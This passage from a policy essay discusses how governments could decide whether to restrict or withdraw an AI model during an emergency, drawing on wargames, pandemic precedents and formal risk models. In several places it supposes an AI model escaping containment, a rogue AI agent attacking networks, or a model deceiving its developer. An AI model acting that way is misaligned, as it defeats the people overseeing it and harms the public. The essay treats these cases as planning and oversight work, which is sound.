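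Governments can already force a company to act in some cases. In 2026, for example, an order made Anthropic switch off two of its models. But the official who holds the power may be reluctant to use it. Players in the European exercises hesitated to act against FlowGPT's developer because the state had publicly backed and funded it, so acting meant admitting a governance failure and damaging a strategic asset. Their reluctance resembles the fear of blame that kept American officials from stating the odds of a swine flu pandemic in 1976.

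### Reasons to expect less use than in a pandemic

Pandemics and bank failures have left records that analysts can learn from, but a severe AI emergency would have few or no precedents. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds. In the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, four years before Three Mile Island, nuclear engineers estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident by breaking it down into smaller failures and estimating the chance of each. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* proposes the same approach for AI and predicts that the first estimates will be imperfect, as the reactor study's were.

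However, Jackson and colleagues point out that the reactor method assumes engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. A general-purpose AI model works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. So the method probably suits narrow questions, such as how much a model helps with one type of cyberattack, better than it suits loss of control.

Officials may also have less time in an AI emergency. Decision analysts struggled to influence Covid-19 policy even when they had months, and officials might have only hours to contain an escaped model. In the European exercises, players without an agreed threshold for a national crisis spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. The American players in Smith's exercises faced an attack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Not knowing whether more attacks would follow, they leaned towards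 more aggressive and disruptive action. A minister who had never used a decision tree would probably struggle to start under such pressure.

A framework that covers only the AI model would leave out a choice created by rivalry between states. The American players considered an attack by China an act of war that called for moves to pre-empt China in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. A government can't easily do both, and a mistaken mobilisation is much harder to reverse than a mistaken restriction on software.

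The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They settled on strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and drones. A framework could list these steps for the first hour and leave blame until later.

Finally, any plan for AI will age quickly. Mengesha and colleagues note that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and that fixed American planning scenarios from the mid-2000s kept shaping the government's list of capabilities long after the threats had changed. AI companies have the same problem. Anthropic found that its models already met the literal wording of one of its thresholds. Cut-offs based on costs and harms should last longer than cut-offs that name a capability, because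 officials can replace the 200 in the table without rewriting the rule.

### Reasons to expect more

The strongest reason for optimism about AI is that few parties have to act to carry out a restriction, which gives the options in a framework a clear meaning. Restricting a commercial AI model needs the cooperation of its developer and perhaps a few cloud providers, and the developer can do it with a software change. A lockdown works only if millions of people change what they do, and when Austin declared its strictest stage, its officials could mostly only recommend that businesses and residents comply.

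The advantage disappears once a capable model's weights are public. In the second round of the European exercises, the organisers introduced a competing model with the same capabilities, published weights and few safeguards, and the players lost their leverage over FlowGPT's developer. If attackers in the worked example could make up half of what they lost by switching to such a model, restriction and withdrawal would prevent only half as much harm, and both cut-offs would double, to about 14% and 67%. A government should therefore know before an emergency how good the best open models are at the task in question.

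Some first steps are also reversible. Suppose the losses in the table build up evenly over ten days, and investigators can find out within two days whether the report is true. With a 20% chance that it is, restricting the model for all ten days has an expected loss of 22. If the government restricts the model for two days, then withdraws it if the report is true or lifts the restriction if it is false, the expected loss is 9.2. The British government couldn't do this in 2001 with healthy animals on farms next to infected ones, because a cull can't be undone.

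Even a reversible restriction can do harm. A hospital that relies on the model for scheduling could lose two days of operations, and some customers might not return to the model. Governments may also find it harder to lift a restriction than to impose one, since the official who lifts it will take the blame if the attacks resume.

| | Past crises | AI emergency | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|
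| Similar events on record | Several influenza pandemics, hundreds of bank failures | Hardly any | Less |
| Who holds the evidence | Hospitals, laboratories, bank supervisors | Mostly the developer | Less |
| Time for the first decision | Days to weeks | Possibly hours | Less, unless officials have prepared the options |
| Foreign rivals | A side issue in most cases | May decide the response | Less |
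| Who must comply | Whole populations in a lockdown | A few firms, unless the weights are public | More |
| Undoing the first step | Impossible after a cull, slow after a school closure | Often quick | More |

Officials in the exercises also wanted a framework. Smith's players asked for a detailed response plan and said the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one. Shamir's players asked for escalation thresholds agreed in advance. But officials who want a framework may not follow it, and British ministers did not follow their own alert levels in May 2020, though they could have.

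Exercises are weak evidence of what officials would really do, because players don't lose office over a bad move and the organisers choose the scenario. Of the 50 players in Smith's four sessions, 17 were current or former officials, and 11 of those were in a single session. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) covers 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about possible AI futures, but its lessons come from questioning the game's three senior facilitators. Exercises are better at showing what players lacked, and in both the American and European ones players lacked plans and independent evidence.

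### Earlier attempts to model AI risk formally

Researchers have been trying to turn arguments about AI into formal models for at least a decade. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) used fault trees, which show how smaller events combine into a disaster, and influence diagrams, which show how decisions and uncertainties affect one another. The model covered AI that repeatedly improves itself and the steps people might take to prevent a catastrophe. It was meant as a foundation for decision analysis, but its parts needed numbers before analysts could use it to compare options.

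The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project was more ambitious. Its 2022 summary report maps the main disagreements about catastrophic AI risk and how they depend on one another. The map covers how soon machines might match people, whether progress might come in jumps, how much safety research might help, and how people might lose control. The first version of the project's software could take in probability estimates, partly to support decisions.

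Project members later built a numerical version, which they describe in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. They started from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that breaks an existential catastrophe into six steps, such as it becoming possible to build strategically capable AI systems and people deploying systems that seek power. Users estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and the software multiplies the six probabilities.

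Multiplying the probabilities of the steps magnifies small disagreements about them. The chance of catastrophe comes out at 0.4% if every step is given 40%, and 26% if every step is given 80%. The expert reviewers' median was 9.15%, but their results varied enormously, and a few rejected the breakdown altogether. The project's members conclude that any expected-value calculation using a pooled figure would be hard to defend, and they suggest modelling the spread of opinion itself. On their fitted curve, about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17%, and about 5% above 27%.

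That is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single number, but less serious for a choice among a few options. The project's members give the example of one expert saying 15% and another 80%. If those were estimates that the report about the hospital attacks was true, the first expert would restrict the model and the second would withdraw it. If the harms were ten times as large, both would withdraw it. Disagreement about a probability matters only when the estimates fall on opposite sides of a cut-off, so the analyst should find the cut-offs first and argue about the probability only if it still matters.

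The project's members also cite a success outside AI. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had argued for decades about what to do with huge oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. After analysts introduced a model that let the parties examine one another's assumptions, 20 of 22 organisations agreed on the same plan, and the state made it law. The example is encouraging, but it comes from advocates of the method, and the parties didn't have to decide within days.

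MTAIR and its successor mainly estimate how likely catastrophe is over several decades, which makes them closer to predictive models than decision models. Neither was built for choosing among emergency measures. A minister could believe the risk of catastrophe is 9% and still not know whether to restrict a particular AI model today.

Methods for deep uncertainty are designed for situations where experts will go on disagreeing. Mengesha and colleagues apply them to AI crises through capability-based planning. In their pilot, the very worst scenarios required only one family of capabilities beyond those needed for less extreme catastrophes, namely the ability to contain computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. The result comes from a handful of ratings, but it suggests that preparing for the worst cases could require few extra capabilities.

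Mengesha's method helps a government decide what to build, but not when to act. The table for the hospital attacks covers only when to act, so it is useless if the government has no means of restricting the model. A government could sensibly use deep-uncertainty methods in the years before an emergency, when there is time to run hundreds of scenarios, and a short table with cut-offs once the emergency has begun. Robust decision making could also help design the table by searching for options that do tolerably well whether the harm figure is 200 or 2,000.

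### AI systems as analysts

The biggest single reason governments neglected formal decision analysis in past crises was a shortage of analysts in the room, and AI systems could greatly ease that shortage. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) describes a system, building on MTAIR, that turns written arguments about AI into formal probability models. A government could use something similar to turn conflicting advice into a diagram showing where the advisers disagree, or to rebuild last year's model overnight for a new type of attack.

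The tool might split what a human reader sees as one argument into two separate claims and lose the connection between them. Meyer's own *Discussion* chapter gives the example of a sentence saying that technical methods might make AI safe but that commercial incentives could leave those methods insufficient. The connection can matter more than either claim, because it is the reason to multiply the two probabilities instead of treating them separately.

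Mengesha's team tried using language models to rate government capabilities, since a full set of ratings would take thousands of expert judgements. The team said that researchers would have to check such ratings against those of experts before using them. That is reasonable for planning, when there is time to check, but during an emergency officials would have less chance to catch the AI system's mistakes. An AI system would also make it easier for officials to alter a model themselves. The British Treasury altered an epidemic model in 2021, which alarmed one scientific adviser.

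Officials may also have reason to distrust the AI doing the analysis. If the emergency concerns a model that may be deceiving its developer, the government shouldn't ask that model, or a closely related one, to estimate the probability of deception. A government that plans to use AI for analysis therefore needs access to systems from more than one developer, on computers that don't depend on the company under suspicion.

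AI could also make rehearsal cheaper. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 wargame in which NATO defence attachés faced a hypothetical Arctic crisis, to test whether an AI system could credibly play a hostile state. If such systems become good enough, officials could practise without assembling a team of experts to play the other side. But no AI system can tell a minister how many cancelled operations are worth accepting to stop an attack, so faster analysis would mostly mean that the minister faces that question sooner.

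### Designing a framework that officials would use

Governments should make the value judgements before an emergency, because they can't consult the public in a few hours. English health officials had no time to do so in March 2020, when they tried to write rules for allocating intensive care beds. For AI, this means agreeing how much disruption to ordinary users is acceptable to prevent a given amount of harm. A parliament could debate whether stopping an attack that would shut ten hospitals justifies a day without a widely used AI service. Ministers would then be applying a public decision in the emergency, which should also make them less afraid of blame.

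Prepared frameworks should also settle some factual judgements. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus that escaped by accident and caused a pandemic. The players' advice depended on a few issues, such as whether AI greatly changes the biological threat or only adds to it, and whether to restrict AI models or pursue particular groups. Experts can debate these issues for months before an emergency, and a framework can record their conclusions.

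The list of options should be short. Austin's modellers worked with four stages of restrictions, and Shea and colleagues' pandemic exercise compared four reopening rules, partly because some models couldn't handle more. Three or four is also about as many as a minister can hold in mind. At least one option should be a partial step that keeps the others open, as stockpiling the swine flu vaccine would have done in 1976. A second-choice option should also be ready in detail, as the Treasury's 2008 memo illustrates, because officials eventually used an option other than the one they had preferred.

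The framework should name the person who decides, and a deputy, so that nobody assumes it is someone else's job, as happened with Japan's radiation maps in 2011. Mengesha's team recommends assigning a lead institution to each type of AI crisis in advance, and a lead office within it where possible. The named official also needs legal power to demand the developer's logs, and governments could write a duty to hand them over into contracts now. Shamir's players saw public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information from developers.

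It is harder to say whether triggers should be legally binding. Binding triggers have worked better than voluntary ones, but a law that forced a government to withdraw a model at 33% would encourage officials to report 32%. It would be better for a credible report to lead to a temporary restriction unless the named official refuses in writing, and for ministers to decide on withdrawal.

Officials should practise the procedure often enough for it to become routine. Japan's nuclear drills never covered missing data, so some AI drills should include a developer that won't answer the phone or that plays down the problem.

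CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* is a pair of exercises that the American cybersecurity agency ran with companies and foreign partners. The first explored how government and industry could share information about threats, and more than 50 experts spent four hours on it, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Such exercises are a start, but they should also make players choose and record how long the players take to do so.

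Practice takes little time by government standards. The sessions in Smith's study lasted two hours and had 10 to 16 players, so four a year would need at most 128 hours of players' time. RAND's researchers are considering giving future players ready-made playbooks to criticise. If they gave the playbook to only half of the groups, they would learn whether it changes what players choose and how fast they choose it. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI emergencies.

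Frameworks need the review points that the 1976 swine flu programme lacked, both during and between emergencies. In the hospital example, the government could review the restriction whenever the estimated chance moved above 33% or below 7%, and let it lapse after three days unless the named official renewed it and gave reasons. Between emergencies, officials should revisit the harm figures and the list of options at least once a year, and whenever a developer releases a much more capable model or somebody publishes the weights of a comparable one.
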